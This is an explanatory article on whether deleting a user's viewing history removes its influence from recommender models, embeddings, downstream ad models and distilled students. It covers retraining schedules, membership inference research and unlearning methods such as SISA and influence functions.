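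With 5,000 likes, her contribution would almost never change the order of a feed. With five, it easily could. At the extreme, she is the only person who ever watched the video, and everything the model has learned about it from behaviour comes from her. Amazon Personalize, a service that trains recommenders for other companies, has a rule for something close to this. According to AWS's *Deleting users and their data with a data deletion job*, an item will no longer appear in recommendations if only the deleted users had interacted with it and the customer hadn't listed it anywhere else. (AWS is Amazon's cloud-computing business.)

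Real audiences vary widely in size. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a recommender built at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. In its data, the ID numbers of popular users and items may occur millions of times, while unpopular ones occur no more than ten times. To save memory, the system doesn't give the rarest IDs an embedding, so a video with three views may not have one for Hanna to influence. Her influence is probably greatest on videos with just enough views to get one.

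Hanna's views are a tiny share of the data that trains the whole model. The short-video platform in *Inherit4Rec* (2026) produces about 50 billion training examples a day from a single page of its app, or 700 billion over a fortnight. Her 200 views would be one in every 3.5 billion of those examples.

*Selective and Collaborative Influence Function for Efficient Recommendation Unlearning* (2023) compares a model's parameters before and after removing all of one user's data. That user's embedding changed most, while other users' embeddings and the remaining parameters barely changed. Removing single interactions made an insignificant difference. If a model learns an embedding for each user ID, the platform can therefore remove the largest trace of a person without retraining by deleting their embedding along with the record.

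An experiment in *Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations* (Oh, Ustun and colleagues, 2022) seems to suggest the opposite. The researchers deleted, added or replaced one randomly chosen interaction, retrained the model, and compared everyone's recommendations with the old ones. They removed all other randomness from training, so any difference had to come from the changed interaction. Across four types of model, that one change drastically altered the ranked lists of all users.

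The accuracy of the lists hardly changed, though. In one model, a standard score for how high the right item ranked went from 0.8250 to 0.8241. Many slightly different models fit the same data about equally well, and a small change in the data can lead training to a different one. The new lists are then about as accurate as the old ones, and the differences may have nothing to do with the taste of the person whose interaction changed. The datasets were also small, with between 980 and 4,675 users. So a stranger's feed may well depend on whether Hanna watched a certain video, but more because small changes in the data can have arbitrary effects on training than because the model has passed on her interest in fasting.

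### Starting again or carrying on

A platform can remove Hanna's influence by training a new model from scratch on the remaining data. The new model starts with fresh weights, and her views are no longer in the training set, so they can't affect the result.

Some platforms do work this way. AWS's *Maintaining recommendation relevance* explains that Amazon Personalize retrains its standard recommenders every seven days, creating "entirely new models" from all the data in the customer's datasets. Deleting a user can take up to a day, and until the deletion finishes, the service still uses that person's data in any training it does. If a shop asked it to delete Hanna's data on 10 February, the deletion should finish by the 11th, and the weekly retraining should replace the old model by about the 18th. Customers with custom models have to make sure they create a new version after the deletion.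 If they forget and automatic training is off, the old model stays in use.

Elsewhere, a deletion can take longer to affect the model. *ERASE* (Lubitzsch, de Rijke and Schelter, 2026), a benchmark for unlearning methods, reports interviews with senior team leaders at European companies whose recommenders have millions of users. They said that deletion requests take effect in the models only after the weekly or monthly retraining, which can take up to a day. They also doubted that existing unlearning methods would be efficient enough to use between retrainings. With a monthly schedule, Hanna could delete her history on 2 February, and the model that everyone uses on 1 March could still have been trained on it.

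These interviews are valuable because companies rarely discuss the subject in public. A delay of a month is the better outcome, and it assumes that the model is retrained from scratch, which is often too expensive on the largest platforms. *TBGRecall* (2025), about a shopping recommender, reports that ordinary training on a single day's user data took five days on 128 graphics processors, so a system trained that way would fall further behind every day.

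The usual solution is incremental training, which continues from the existing weights and uses only or mostly new data. This saves a great deal of computing, but the existing weights were shaped by the data of everyone in the earlier training set.

The small recommender shows what happens to that influence. Imagine two copies of it, one trained with Hanna's like and one without. The first number in the fasting video's embedding is 0.55 in one copy and 0.50 in the other, a gap of 0.05. Both copies then train on the same new viewers. Each time someone at (1, 0) watches the video, the gap shrinks by a tenth, whether or not that person likes it:

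new gap = 0.9 × old gap

After 10 such viewers the gap is 0.017, and after 50 it is 0.0003. It never reaches zero, but on a popular video it soon becomes too small to matter.

This only works if people like Hanna keep watching the video. A viewer at (0, 1) changes only the second number, so the gap stays the same. If nobody watches the video again, its embedding stays at (0.55, 0.5) for as long as the platform keeps it. Her influence therefore fades more slowly on obscure videos, where it was larger to begin with, than on popular ones.

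Her influence can also spread before it fades. While the video is at 0.55, training uses that number to adjust the embeddings of other people who watch it, and those embeddings then affect other videos. *A Survey on Recommendation Unlearning* (2024) warns that a model can relearn removed data in this way from the related interactions that remain.

### How often platforms start afresh

ByteDance's Monolith was an early published example of a recommender that trains continuously. It turned user actions into training examples as they arrived and sent the updated embeddings to the live recommender every few minutes, so a like could affect other people's feeds the same evening. Engineers retrained the model on stored data when they changed its design, and that would have been when a deletion took effect.

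Monolith also automatically deleted embeddings after their users or items had been inactive for a set time. If Hanna had left the app for good, Monolith would eventually have deleted her embedding without any request from her. But if she had kept watching running videos, her ID would have stayed active and Monolith would have kept her embedding. It would also have kept the embeddings of fasting videos that other people still watched.

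More recent papers on industrial recommenders describe similar routines with different amounts of data. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) describes a recommender deployed online that trains each day on that day's interactions. The recommender in *Causality Enhancement for Cross-Domain Recommendation* (2025) trains all its weights daily on a single day's data. During the day it continues from the previous day's saved weights and updates only the embedding tables. *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025) describes weekly updates on the past 14 days of clicks and purchases.

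With windows this short, deletion comes too late to make much difference to the weights. Suppose Hanna's app uses a 14-day window and updates its model on 10 February. The window reaches back to 27 January, so it includes only the last five days of her diet videos. The next weekly update will include none of them, whether or not she deletes anything. The model has already learned from all 200 views, so deleting them early on 10 February would only keep five days of viewing out of one update.

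Deletion matters more when a platform returns to its older data. *GenPage* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model Netflix has tested that builds the whole home page. Every day, Netflix continues training from the previous day's weights, using the latest data and a sample of older data so that the model doesn't lose what it learned before. From time to time, Netflix also retrains the model from scratch on a long stretch of history. If a member's old viewing is still in the database, it can be used again in either kind of training. Deleting it prevents that, and the next full retraining should remove the influence it has already had. How soon that happens depends on Netflix, which can adjust the interval between full retrainings.

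Platforms sometimes retrain models from scratch for reasons other than deletion requests, but the retraining helps with those requests too. *On the Practice of Scaling Search Conversion Rate Prediction* (2026) describes a model that predicts which search results lead to a purchase or similar action. It reports that continuing from an existing model gave about the same quality as training from scratch. The engineers still retrain the base model periodically, partly because small errors could otherwise build up from one update to the next.

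However, a new model isn't always trained from scratch. *Inherit4Rec* presents a way to build a larger recommender by copying the parameters of a smaller one and then continuing to train. A platform could announce a new model whose initial weights came from one trained on Hanna's January views. When the platform last trained a model from scratch, and on what data, matters more to her than when it last trained one.

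### Can anyone find a person's traces?

Researchers look for such traces with membership inference, an attack that uses a model's behaviour to infer whether certain data were in its training set. They often measure success by the AUC, which is the chance that the attack gives a randomly chosen member of the training set a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.

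*Membership Inference Attacks Against Recommender Systems* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2021) was the first study to try this on recommenders. The attacker could see only a person's past interactions and the list of items the system recommended, not its scores or weights. The attack averaged the embeddings of the past items and those of the recommended items, then measured the distance between the two averages. If they were close, the person's data had probably been used to train the system. To find the cutoff, the attacker built a shadow recommender, an imitation of the system trained on similar data.

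In the best case, where the attacker knew which algorithm the target used and had data of the same kind, the AUC was 0.987. When the attacker guessed the algorithm wrongly, the AUC fell from 0.929 to 0.827 on a set of music data but rose from 0.871 to 0.931 in one test on film ratings.

These numbers are weak evidence about the shared weights, because people outside the training set were given the most popular items. The attack only had to tell a personal list from a list of bestsellers. Zhang and colleagues tested a defence that gave those people a random selection from a wider range of popular items, without changing the model's recommendations for the people it had trained on. This alone made the attack more than 12, 33 or 41 per cent less effective, depending on the algorithm.

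The same weakness affects *Shadow-Free Membership Inference Attacks* (2024), which needs no imitation recommender. It checks whether someone's recommendations look more like their own history or what is generally popular. He, Chen and colleagues (2025) object in their survey, *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender Systems*, that many current recommenders can personalise a feed from recent history alone, even for people who were never in the training data. Two people with similar tastes may also get similar recommendations when only one of them was in the training set.

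Such an attack could also be wrong in the other direction. If Hanna deletes her history, the app has no record on which to base recommendations and may fill her feed with popular videos. The attack would then classify her as a non-member, even though the shared weights had not changed.

A closer match to her situation is an attack on single interactions, such as one view of one fasting video. He, Gu and Chen (2025), in *RecPS*, built one to help platforms work out which interactions are most exposed. They train many versions of a recommender, each on a random half of the data, and record the probability each version gives to interactions it hasn't seen. If the real model gives one of these interactions an unusually high probability, it probably trained on it. They then compare how often the attack is right with how often it raises a false alarm:

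score = ln(true positive rate / false positive rate)

If the attack detects 10 per cent of the views that were in the training set and wrongly flags 1 per cent of those that weren't, the score is ln 10, or about 2.3. A score of 0 means the attack does no better than guessing. RecPS detected considerably more of the interactions in the training set, at low false-alarm rates, than the best earlier attack on single interactions.

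The attack also needs more access, because the attacker has to see the probability the model gives to each item and have suitable data to train all those versions. A platform has both, but someone scrolling through Hanna's feed sees only the order of the videos. The survey found that lists of ten or fewer recommendations often give only a weak signal.

Recommenders based on language models may be more exposed. *Membership Inference Attack Against Large Language Model-Based Recommendation Systems* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on models given extra training on people's ratings and listening histories, written out as text. The attacker knows 5 per cent of that training data and can use the model's numerical outputs. The attacker trains a second model to respond differently to people known to be in the data and people known not to be, then uses its responses to classify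 everyone else.

The table gives the AUC in per cent for one of the language models, T5, on four datasets.

| Attack | Last.FM (music) | MovieLens (films) | Book-Crossing (books) | Delicious (bookmarks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How predictable the text is to the model | 52 | 49 | 49 | 50 |
| Shadow model | 64 | 68 | 55 | 52 |
| Best older attack, based on the least likely words | 65 | 86 | 87 | 63 |
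| Li and colleagues' attack | 67 | 90 | 94 | 68 |

The new attack beats the best older one by only 1 to 7 points, but two different methods do well on films and books, which makes it more believable that the models retain something about their training data. The datasets were small, with about 2,000 to 114,000 examples, and small datasets are easier to memorise. A platform with billions of examples a day would probably be much harder to attack, especially if, like Monolith, it trains on each example only once.

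Some language-model recommenders keep people's data in the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers, rather than in the weights. The system picks a few users' histories from its database and includes them as examples of good recommendations. He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, found that these examples can leak. An attacker asks for recommendations for the targeted person and counts how many match that person's earlier ones. If the model repeats more than a certain number, the person's history was probably in the prompt. On one large model, the best cut-off was between six and ten films. Instructing the model to vary its answers didn't reliably stop the attack.

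This kind of trace is far easier to delete. Once Hanna's history is gone from the database, the system can't put it into the next prompt, and no retraining is necessary.

The same researchers also tested whether language models had memorised MovieLens, a public set of film ratings, during their original training. They showed each model all but the last of a person's films and asked for the missing one. The models were right for between 0.03 and 0.22 per cent of users. Choosing at random among the 3,700 films would be right about 0.03 per cent of the time, and some of the successes beyond that could be good guesses about what people watch next. The results therefore show very little sign that the models remembered individual people.

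All these attacks used public datasets and models that the researchers had set up themselves. The attacks show that a recommender can contain detectable traces of individuals, but not that an outsider could find traces of Hanna in a commercial one.

### Does it matter if something stays behind?

Making the model forget Hanna's data would probably change her own feed very little. The model also learned to link fasting videos with running videos from other people's viewing, and in the hair-loss experiment even complete retraining didn't make the unwanted products appear any less often.

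A modern recommender also depends heavily on the information it is given about a person when it makes a recommendation. Netflix's home-page model takes the member's history as its prompt. When Wang and colleagues improved the information in that prompt, the model's error fell by around 6.9 per cent in total, while making the model seven and a half times larger reduced it by only about 1.3 per cent. They also found that a member's latest actions in the app quickly changed the recommendations, and that this effect faded after a day or two. These results suggest that if diet videos return to Hanna's feed after a deletion, her remaining likes, her follows or her latest viewing are much more likely to be the cause than the model's weights, although the study didn't measure what a deleted user leaves behind.

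The main exception is an embedding tied to her user ID. Unless the app deletes that too, it can cause the recommender to keep showing her diet videos even when her history is empty.

People who care about privacy can accept all of this and still object, because they worry that someone could use the model to find out that a particular person watched a particular thing. An average is a poor measure of that risk. As the survey points out, it is more sensitive to learn that a patient was treated for HIV than for flu, and a single person also has more influence on the rarer item. For Hanna, a fasting clip with ten million views reveals almost nothing, but a video with thirty views for people recovering from an eating disorder could reveal a lot.

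Averages can hide such a case even in a careful assessment. RecPS calculates a user's overall risk as the average of the scores for all their interactions, so that people with long histories don't get a higher score just because they watched more. Suppose 199 of Hanna's views score 0.1 and the recovery video scores 3. Her average is 0.11, which looks safe. She would need to see the individual scores to know that the recovery video wasn't.

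Deletions also need to be judged by their combined effect. If 5,000 people liked a video and one asks the platform to forget her like, the platform can reasonably say that her influence is negligible. If 1,000 of them ask, it could truthfully give each person the same answer, but together they account for a fifth of what the model learned about the video from likes.

The remaining risk depends largely on who can use the model. Other users see a list of videos and would struggle to learn anything about Hanna from it. An employee who can query the model directly, or a thief who has copied it, can use the stronger attacks. The platform could find out which of her 200 views are most exposed, but only before it deletes the record, because afterwards it no longer knows which videos to check.

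## Does the deletion reach other models built from the same data?

A deletion may not reach downstream models, which are trained on the same interactions as a recommender or on the recommender's embeddings or predictions. Even after Hanna resets her Instagram feed, the models that choose her ads or her suggested posts on Threads may still hold traces of her January views. Outsiders usually can't check. Companies have published a lot about how one person's behaviour reaches dozens or even hundreds of models, but much less about what happens when that person deletes something.

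### One embedding, many models

Working out what someone likes from years of behaviour takes a lot of computation, so large platforms often do it once and share the result among several models. *DV365* (Lyu, Tyagi and colleagues, 2025) describes an Instagram model that condenses up to 70,000 of a person's past interactions, 40,000 on average, into a single embedding. Fifteen models across Instagram and Threads use that embedding as an input. Instagram stores about 3 billion of these embeddings and updates them every few hours.

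If Instagram erased Hanna's January views, the next update should produce an embedding without them, and all 15 models would receive it. But the reset is probably only a date cut-off for the feed, in which case the shared embedding could still include those views.

The effect on Hanna would depend on how the model summarises her history. It averages her interactions in 200 ways, for instance by type of action or over the past 3 or 7 days. Her 200 diet videos make up half a per cent of an average of 40,000 videos. But if 40 of the 400 videos she has ever liked are about dieting, they make up a tenth of the average for likes. The engineers wanted the embedding to capture "stable interest", so it should give little weight to a two-week binge.

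A new embedding wouldn't undo what the 15 models had already learned from her old one.

At Pinterest, an old embedding can also persist for a while after its source has gone. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupled Entity Representation Learning for Pinterest Ads Ranking*, describe user embeddings that feed several ad models. Each day, Pinterest mixes a newly computed embedding with the stored one:

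stored today = 0.8 × stored yesterday + 0.2 × computed today

Suppose Hanna's diet pins disappear from the data and no new embedding reflects them. The old embedding still has a weight of 80 per cent after one day, 21 per cent after a week, 4 per cent after two weeks and just under 1 per cent after three. Pinterest could avoid this delay by clearing the stored embedding when someone deletes their data, but the formula has no such step. The engineers chose the 0.8 weight because it worked best in tests. It raised a downstream model's accuracy score by 0.09 per cent, compared with 0.02 per cent when they kept only the newest embedding.

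Once an embedding exists, other teams can easily find new uses for it. *PinnerFormer* (2022) describes an earlier Pinterest embedding that improved the home feed. Engineers then added it to the ad models to test it on a task it hadn't been trained for, and people clicked on more ads. Snapchat and the job site Indeed also share user embeddings between models, according to *Learning Universal User Representations Leveraging Cross-domain User Intent at Snapchat* (2025) and *Distilling Long-Tail User Behavior into Scalable Embeddings for Job Search* (2026).

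Netflix used to build each new model largely from scratch. Yesu Feng of Netflix described a move to one foundation model, a large general model that supplies many others, in a 2025 talk summarised by the conference organiser AI Engineer. Its embeddings go into a store that automatically records their versions and dates, according to a summary of Netflix's work by the software company ZenML. Those dates could help engineers trace which models used an outdated embedding, but any old versions Netflix keeps would also need to be deleted.

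### From the feed to the ads

Instagram's reset doesn't change ad targeting. Meta (2025) says it trains GEM, its largest ad model, on how people interact with both ads and ordinary content. If Hanna watches a fasting video to the end, GEM may learn from it even if she never taps an ad.

Meta uses GEM to improve hundreds of smaller models that serve users. Some learn from GEM directly, and others from intermediate models that GEM helped train. One of the main techniques is knowledge distillation, in which a small model (the student) is trained to reproduce the predictions of a large one (the teacher). Meta also passes on embeddings and reuses some of GEM's weights in other models.

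In the small recommender from the previous section, Hanna's like raised a fasting video's score for another user from 0.50 to 0.54. A student model trained to reproduce this score learns 0.54, although its training data contain no record of her like. If the platform deletes the like and retrains the recommender from scratch, the recommender's score returns to 0.50. The student model's score stays at 0.54 until someone trains it again.

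Meta's introduction to GEM doesn't mention deletion. By August 2026, the model had trillions of learned numbers in its embedding tables, according to Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026). Meta expects GEM to lead to a single model that ranks both ads and ordinary posts. A reset that covers the feed but not the ads would then be harder to build and to explain to users.

*LFM4Ads* (2025) describes how Weixin, the Chinese version of WeChat, uses a large shared model to supply user embeddings to many smaller ad models. When someone reacts to an ad, the system updates the weights of both the shared model and a smaller one.

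Old data gradually lose their influence on a model that keeps training on new data, but Meta's ad engineers treat this as a problem. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Memento* that models trained on 30 days of data can lose more than half their predictive performance on patterns from six months earlier. To fix this, they keep embeddings of each user's behaviour for about 360 days, group them by week, and retrieve those most relevant to the current request.

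If the system considers showing Hanna an ad for a fasting app in December, it could retrieve what she watched in January, even if she has watched nothing similar since.

Meta also replays old training examples to the models that predict purchases and similar responses to ads. Before each replay, it resets the models' embedding tables, which erases part of what they had learned. It then trains them on recent examples plus a selection from the past year. If Hanna tapped an ad for a fasting app in January, Meta could train on that example again in December. Deleting the example from Meta's store would prevent this, but *Memento* doesn't mention deletion requests.

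### Audiences and outside services

Advertisers can also ask a platform for a lookalike audience, a group of people who resemble their customers. *Async Learned User Embeddings for Ads Delivery Optimization* (2024) describes how Meta computes user embeddings in advance and uses them to build graphs of users. A platform could build a lookalike audience in much the same way, by finding the users whose embeddings are closest to the customers' embeddings, though the paper doesn't describe this use.

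Suppose a diet company's audience includes Hanna because of her January viewing. After she deletes her history, she stays in the audience until the platform recomputes her embedding and then the audience. Meta can set the delay before it recomputes her embedding anywhere from minutes to days. If she was one of the company's original customers, her embedding also helped determine which other people the platform added.

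Embeddings can also pass between advertising services. *Building a User Foundation Model for the Open Web* (2026) describes a system for ads on ordinary websites. When a page has ad space to sell, a data service looks up the visitor's recent history, turns it into an embedding and sends it to the platform that bids for the space. The service keeps at most 16 events per visitor, for up to seven days. For people who have opted out, it uses only the current request. Hanna's January browsing would disappear from this store by the second week of February without any action from her. The bidding platform could still keep an embedding it has already received.

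A shop that rents its recommender from another company, such as Amazon, has to pass Hanna's deletion request on to that company. If the shop deletes her data only from its own database, the outside service still has a copy.

### What people tell a chatbot

A recommender can also use someone's data from a product that has no feed. In *Improving Your Recommendations on Our Apps With AI at Meta*, Meta (2025) announced that it would use people's chats with its AI assistant to personalise content and ads in most regions from 16 December 2025. Someone who chats about hiking might see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails or ads for boots. WhatsApp chats with the assistant affect a person's other Meta accounts only if the person has linked the accounts in Accounts Center, Meta's shared settings menu.

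Suppose Hanna asked the assistant for a three-day fasting plan. Meta promises not to use conversations about health to show people ads, but it isn't clear whether a diet plan counts. The promise also covers only ads, so as worded it would let Meta use the conversation to put more fasting videos in her feed.

Resetting Instagram may not undo this. Meta announced the reset about a year before it started using chats. In its October 2025 announcement, Meta refers people only to Ads Preferences and "other feed controls". It doesn't say there whether a reset makes the recommender ignore earlier chats, or whether deleting a chat also removes an interest Meta inferred from it.

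Roytburg (2025), in *Meta just tied your private AI chats to its ad business*, reported that people can opt out only by not using the assistant. Meta told Fortune that users can "reset or correct an AI" in the settings and that its general privacy policy determines how long it keeps the data. Resetting an AI probably clears the assistant's memory, which isn't the same as clearing what the recommender has learned. If Hanna deletes the chat, she should still check her list of interests in "Your Algorithm".

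### Tracing where the data went

A company can pass on a deletion only if it knows where the data went. In 2021, engineers in Facebook's ad business wrote that they often didn't know, and compared user data to a bottle of ink poured into a lake. *Facebook Doesn’t Know What It Does With Your Data* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2022) describes their leaked document in Motherboard, Vice's technology section.

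They also wrote that they lacked "an adequate level of control and explainability over how our systems use data", so they couldn't confidently promise that Facebook would not use certain data for a certain purpose. They regretted the lack of "closed form systems", in which engineers can list every type of data and everything that happens to it, according to the Australian Computer Society's *Facebook has lost control of your data*.

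Meta replied that the document didn't describe its privacy controls and so couldn't show that the company was breaking the rules, according to Computing's *Facebook has no idea what most of its user data is used for*. That is a fair objection to a legal conclusion, but it doesn't contradict what the engineers wrote about their own systems. Meta has since published work on deletion and on data lineage (recording how data move between systems), so the document is weak evidence about Meta in 2026. It is better evidence of how hard the problem is, because the engineers were writing for colleagues.

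For trained models, the company also needs to know which model learned from which data. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Fishers Harvest Parallel Unlearning in Inherited Model Networks*, propose a graph with an arrow from each model to every model that builds on it. Software first finds the models that trained on the deleted data and then follows the arrows to all their descendants. For Hanna's app, part of the graph might look like this:

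| Model | Learns from | Retrain after |
|---|---|---|
| Shared user model | Interactions | Deleting the record |
| Feed ranking | Interactions, user embeddings | The shared user model |
| Large ad model | Interactions, user embeddings | The shared user model |
| Small ad model | Responses to ads, the large ad model's predictions | The large ad model |

The order matters because a student that retrains before its teacher copies the old teacher. Suppose the small ad model retrains from scratch every Monday, the large one every Tuesday and the shared user model every Wednesday. If Hanna deletes her history on a Tuesday night, the shared model is free of it the next day, the large ad model the following Tuesday, and the small one the Monday after that, 13 days after her request. If the shared model retrained on Wednesday, the large ad model on Thursday and the small one on Friday, all three would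 be free of her history in three days.

The company also needs a rule for models that train on another model's output. A search for Hanna's user number in the small ad model's training data might find nothing, even though the teacher's predictions reflect her views. Under a strict rule, the company would treat those predictions as derived from everything the teacher trained on. With a teacher like GEM, one deletion could then require Meta to retrain hundreds of models. A practical rule would probably be to collect deletion requests and apply them together at the next full retraining.

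No rule could reasonably cover everything Hanna influenced. If her viewing history moved a fasting video up in someone else's feed and that person watched it, the new view is part of that person's history.

Liu and colleagues also tested a way to avoid retraining the models one after another. For each model, they estimated which weights mattered most for the unwanted data, then reduced those weights in all the models at the same time. When they removed a single category, accuracy on that category fell to zero, while accuracy on the others averaged 94.53 per cent. But a whole category of data is probably much easier to find in a model's weights than one person's 200 views.

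### Does a student forget when its teacher does?

A student model can reveal data that was used to train only its teacher. Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, showed this with membership inference on images, text, and shopping and hospital records. In one case, they tested whether they could tell if a photograph of a red parrot had been in the teacher's training data. Using only the student's predictions for ten other images, most of which weren't birds, they were right 73 per cent of the time. Training on the parrot had made the teacher slightly more likely to classify other reddish things as birds, and the student had picked up the same tendency.

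On average, the student was harder to attack than the teacher, but some records gained almost no protection. For 5 per cent of the shopping records, the attack's accuracy fell by less than 5 percentage points. The attacker had to train 100 imitation models.

A platform that checks its student models for such traces could also miss them. *Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that learn from a teacher model's feedback on text the students generate. Tests with fixed reference answers often showed little sign of the teacher's private records, but new text generated by the student could reveal them.

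When an example is removed from a teacher model, the usual way to remove its influence from the student model trained on the teacher's outputs is to retrain the student completely. Quan, Li and Montana (2025), in *Efficient Verified Machine Unlearning for Distillation*, tried to reduce this retraining by dividing both models into parts and using each part of the teacher to train only one part of the student. With each model divided into 32 parts, removing one example from the teacher meant retraining only one part of the student, which was up to about 32 times faster than retraining all of it. On handwritten digits, the student was 97.16 per cent accurate, compared with 97.08 per cent for one trained in the usual way.

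The company has to divide the models before it trains them, so the method can't help with student models it has already trained. It would also need to keep each person's data together. If a platform scattered Hanna's 200 views at random across 32 parts, it would almost certainly have to retrain all 32.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one language model on English and Korean, and another, the teacher, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the teacher until the two gave almost the same answers. When they next trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster, so its weights had kept something that its answers no longer showed. A new model with random starting weights, trained on the same teacher's answers, learned Korean about as slowly as the teacher did.

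None of these studies used a recommender, and a whole language leaves a much larger trace than Hanna's two weeks of activity. But the last experiment is relevant to platforms that keep training their existing models. Correcting a large ad model could gradually correct the predictions of its student models, but leave in their weights some of what they learned from the large model before the correction.

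## Can a recommender be made to forget without full retraining?

Some simple recommenders can delete a view completely in under a second. For neural network recommenders, the faster methods mostly estimate what retraining would have produced. Other methods correct the recommendations but leave the model unchanged.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

Researchers judge these methods against the retrained reference, a model trained from scratch without the forget set. The starting weights and the order of the examples are random, so retraining twice gives two slightly different models. The definitions therefore compare probabilities. Unlearning is exact if it is just as likely as retraining to produce any given model.

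Approximate unlearning allows a small gap. The usual definition borrows from differential privacy, a way of limiting what a result can reveal about one person, as Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues explain in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026). For any set *R* of possible models, it requires that

P(retraining gives a model in R) ≤ e^ε × P(unlearning gives a model in R) + δ

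and that the same holds with retraining and unlearning swapped. The number ε limits how much more likely a result can be under one procedure than under the other, and δ adds a small allowance on top. Suppose 20 per cent of retrained models would put a certain fasting video at the top of Hanna's feed. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.001, unlearning has to produce such a model between 18.0 and 22.2 per cent of the time. If both numbers are zero, the unlearning is exact.

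This standard requires less than Hanna might expect. A retrained model can still make the same prediction about a forgotten example if the remaining data support it. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a shape-recognition model that is made to forget two circles and a star. The remaining data contain several other circles but few stars, so after perfect removal the model still recognises the forgotten circles but not the star. Hanna's diet videos are like the circles, because the data still include many other people's views of the same videos.

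Some researchers propose using "untraining" for removing the influence of specific training examples, called the forget set, and "unlearning" for removing a whole concept, including examples outside that set. Most work on recommenders uses "unlearning" for both. The difference matters when judging methods, because some rank forgotten items lower than retraining would.

*A Survey on Recommendation Unlearning* notes that removing one record from a recommender affects both a user and an item. An exact method therefore has to correct both embeddings.

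### Splitting the data

Engineers can reduce retraining by planning for deletions before they train a recommender. SISA, a method from 2021, splits the data at random into equal pieces and trains a separate model on each. The system combines the models' predictions by a fixed rule, such as an average. When someone deletes an interaction, engineers retrain only the model whose piece contained it.

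Suppose full training takes 100 hours and the time is proportional to the amount of data. With ten equal pieces, each model takes 10 hours, so deleting one view costs 10 hours instead of 100. If a platform has to delete *n* views scattered at random, the average number of pieces it has to retrain is

10 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

Removing 10 views means retraining 6.5 pieces on average, which takes 65 hours. Removing Hanna's 200 views means retraining all ten, so the platform saves no time over full retraining. If it keeps each person's views together in one piece, her request again takes 10 hours, but requests from 30 people on the same day will affect 9.6 pieces on average.

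Splitting also harms collaborative filtering, because a model can link running videos with fasting videos only if its training data includes people who watched both. If the platform scatters views at random over ten pieces, only about a tenth of the pairs of Hanna's views land in the same piece, and no model is trained on both views in the other pairs. Keeping each person's views together preserves the pairs, but each model then learns from only a tenth of the users, and a video with 50 likes may have just five in each piece.

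RecEraser, from 2022, tries to reduce this loss by putting similar users or items in the same piece and training a small network to weight each model's predictions. Alshabanah, Balasubramanian and Annavaram (2025), in *Meta-Learn to Unlearn*, object that this undermines exact deletion. RecEraser measures similarity using embeddings trained on everyone's data before the split. If Hanna's January views put her in a piece with other dieters, she stays there after the deletion, so the split still reflects what she watched. The network that combines the predictions has also learned from the deleted views. Correcting both means going back to the full dataset, which the split was supposed to avoid.

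Their own method returns to a random split and a plain average. To recover some of the lost connections, it uses a few of a person's interactions from all the pieces to adjust a temporary copy of each model just before making recommendations. The system never stores these copies, so no lasting model learns from another piece's data. The method made better recommendations than several earlier ones on four public datasets, but it shifts some of the computation from deletion to each time the system makes recommendations.

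The savings from splitting can disappear. Prakash, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Obliviate*, tested RecEraser on a million film ratings, with deletions for a fifth of all users. Unlearning took 509 seconds, compared with 484 for training all the pieces from scratch.

### Estimating how the weights would have moved

Influence methods keep the trained model and calculate how its weights would differ if the forget set had never been there. The basic formula takes one step of Newton's method, an old technique for finding the lowest point of a curve:

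θ′ = θ + H⁻¹g

Here θ is the trained weights and θ′ is the corrected weights. The vector *g* is the slope of the forget set's part of the training error, measured at the trained weights. The Hessian, *H*, describes the curvature of the total error, or how quickly its slope changes as the weights change. Multiplying by H⁻¹ extends division by the curvature from one weight to many.

At the end of training, the slopes from all the examples cancel out. If engineers remove Hanna's examples, the remaining slopes no longer cancel, and the formula estimates how far the weights have to move for them to cancel again.

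The earlier example of a video whose embedding is the average of its five fans' embeddings shows how good the estimate is. Hanna's first number is 1 and everyone else's is 0.5, so the video's is 0.6. An average minimises the squared distances to the individual numbers. If each person's error is half the squared distance, the slope of Hanna's part is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, and the curvature is 5, one for each fan. The formula gives

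0.6 + (−0.4 / 5) = 0.52

The correct answer is 0.50, the average without Hanna, so one step removes four fifths of her influence. With 50 fans, the video starts at 0.51 and the formula gives 0.5002, almost exactly right. The approximation works well when the forget set is a small part of the data behind the weights, so it is less accurate for obscure videos.

Prakash and colleagues print the formula with a minus sign, but their derivation gives a plus sign. Using the minus sign here would move the video to 0.68, closer to Hanna.

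The formula also assumes that training has reached a point where the slopes cancel, which may never happen if a platform keeps updating its model with new data. For a model with a million weights, the Hessian *H* has a trillion entries, so every practical method avoids calculating it in full.

SCIF, the 2023 method from the study that measured how little one user changes other people's embeddings, corrects only some of the weights. According to Lubitzsch and colleagues, it also includes some retained examples in the calculation to limit damage elsewhere. IFRU, introduced in *Recommendation Unlearning via Influence Function* (2023), estimates both the direct and indirect effects of a deletion.

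Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) compared such methods in *Learning to Fast Unrank in Collaborative Filtering Recommendation*. They deleted 5 per cent of the films from LightGCN, a recommender that builds embeddings from the network of users and items. A method that takes a single Newton step finished in half a second but scored only 0.03 on NDCG, a standard measure of ranking quality, compared with 0.20 for the retrained model. IFRU kept the score at 0.20 but took 61 seconds, longer than the 47 seconds needed for retraining. On a much larger set of book data, IFRU was faster, taking 199 seconds compared with 8,601 for retraining.

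Obliviate, published by Prakash and colleagues in July 2026, makes three changes, the first of which is to how the curvature is estimated. Many models are trained with Adam, a training algorithm that keeps a running average of the squared slope for each weight. Obliviate uses these averages in place of the Hessian and divides each weight's part of *g* by the square root of its average. This takes almost no extra computation but ignores how the weights interact.

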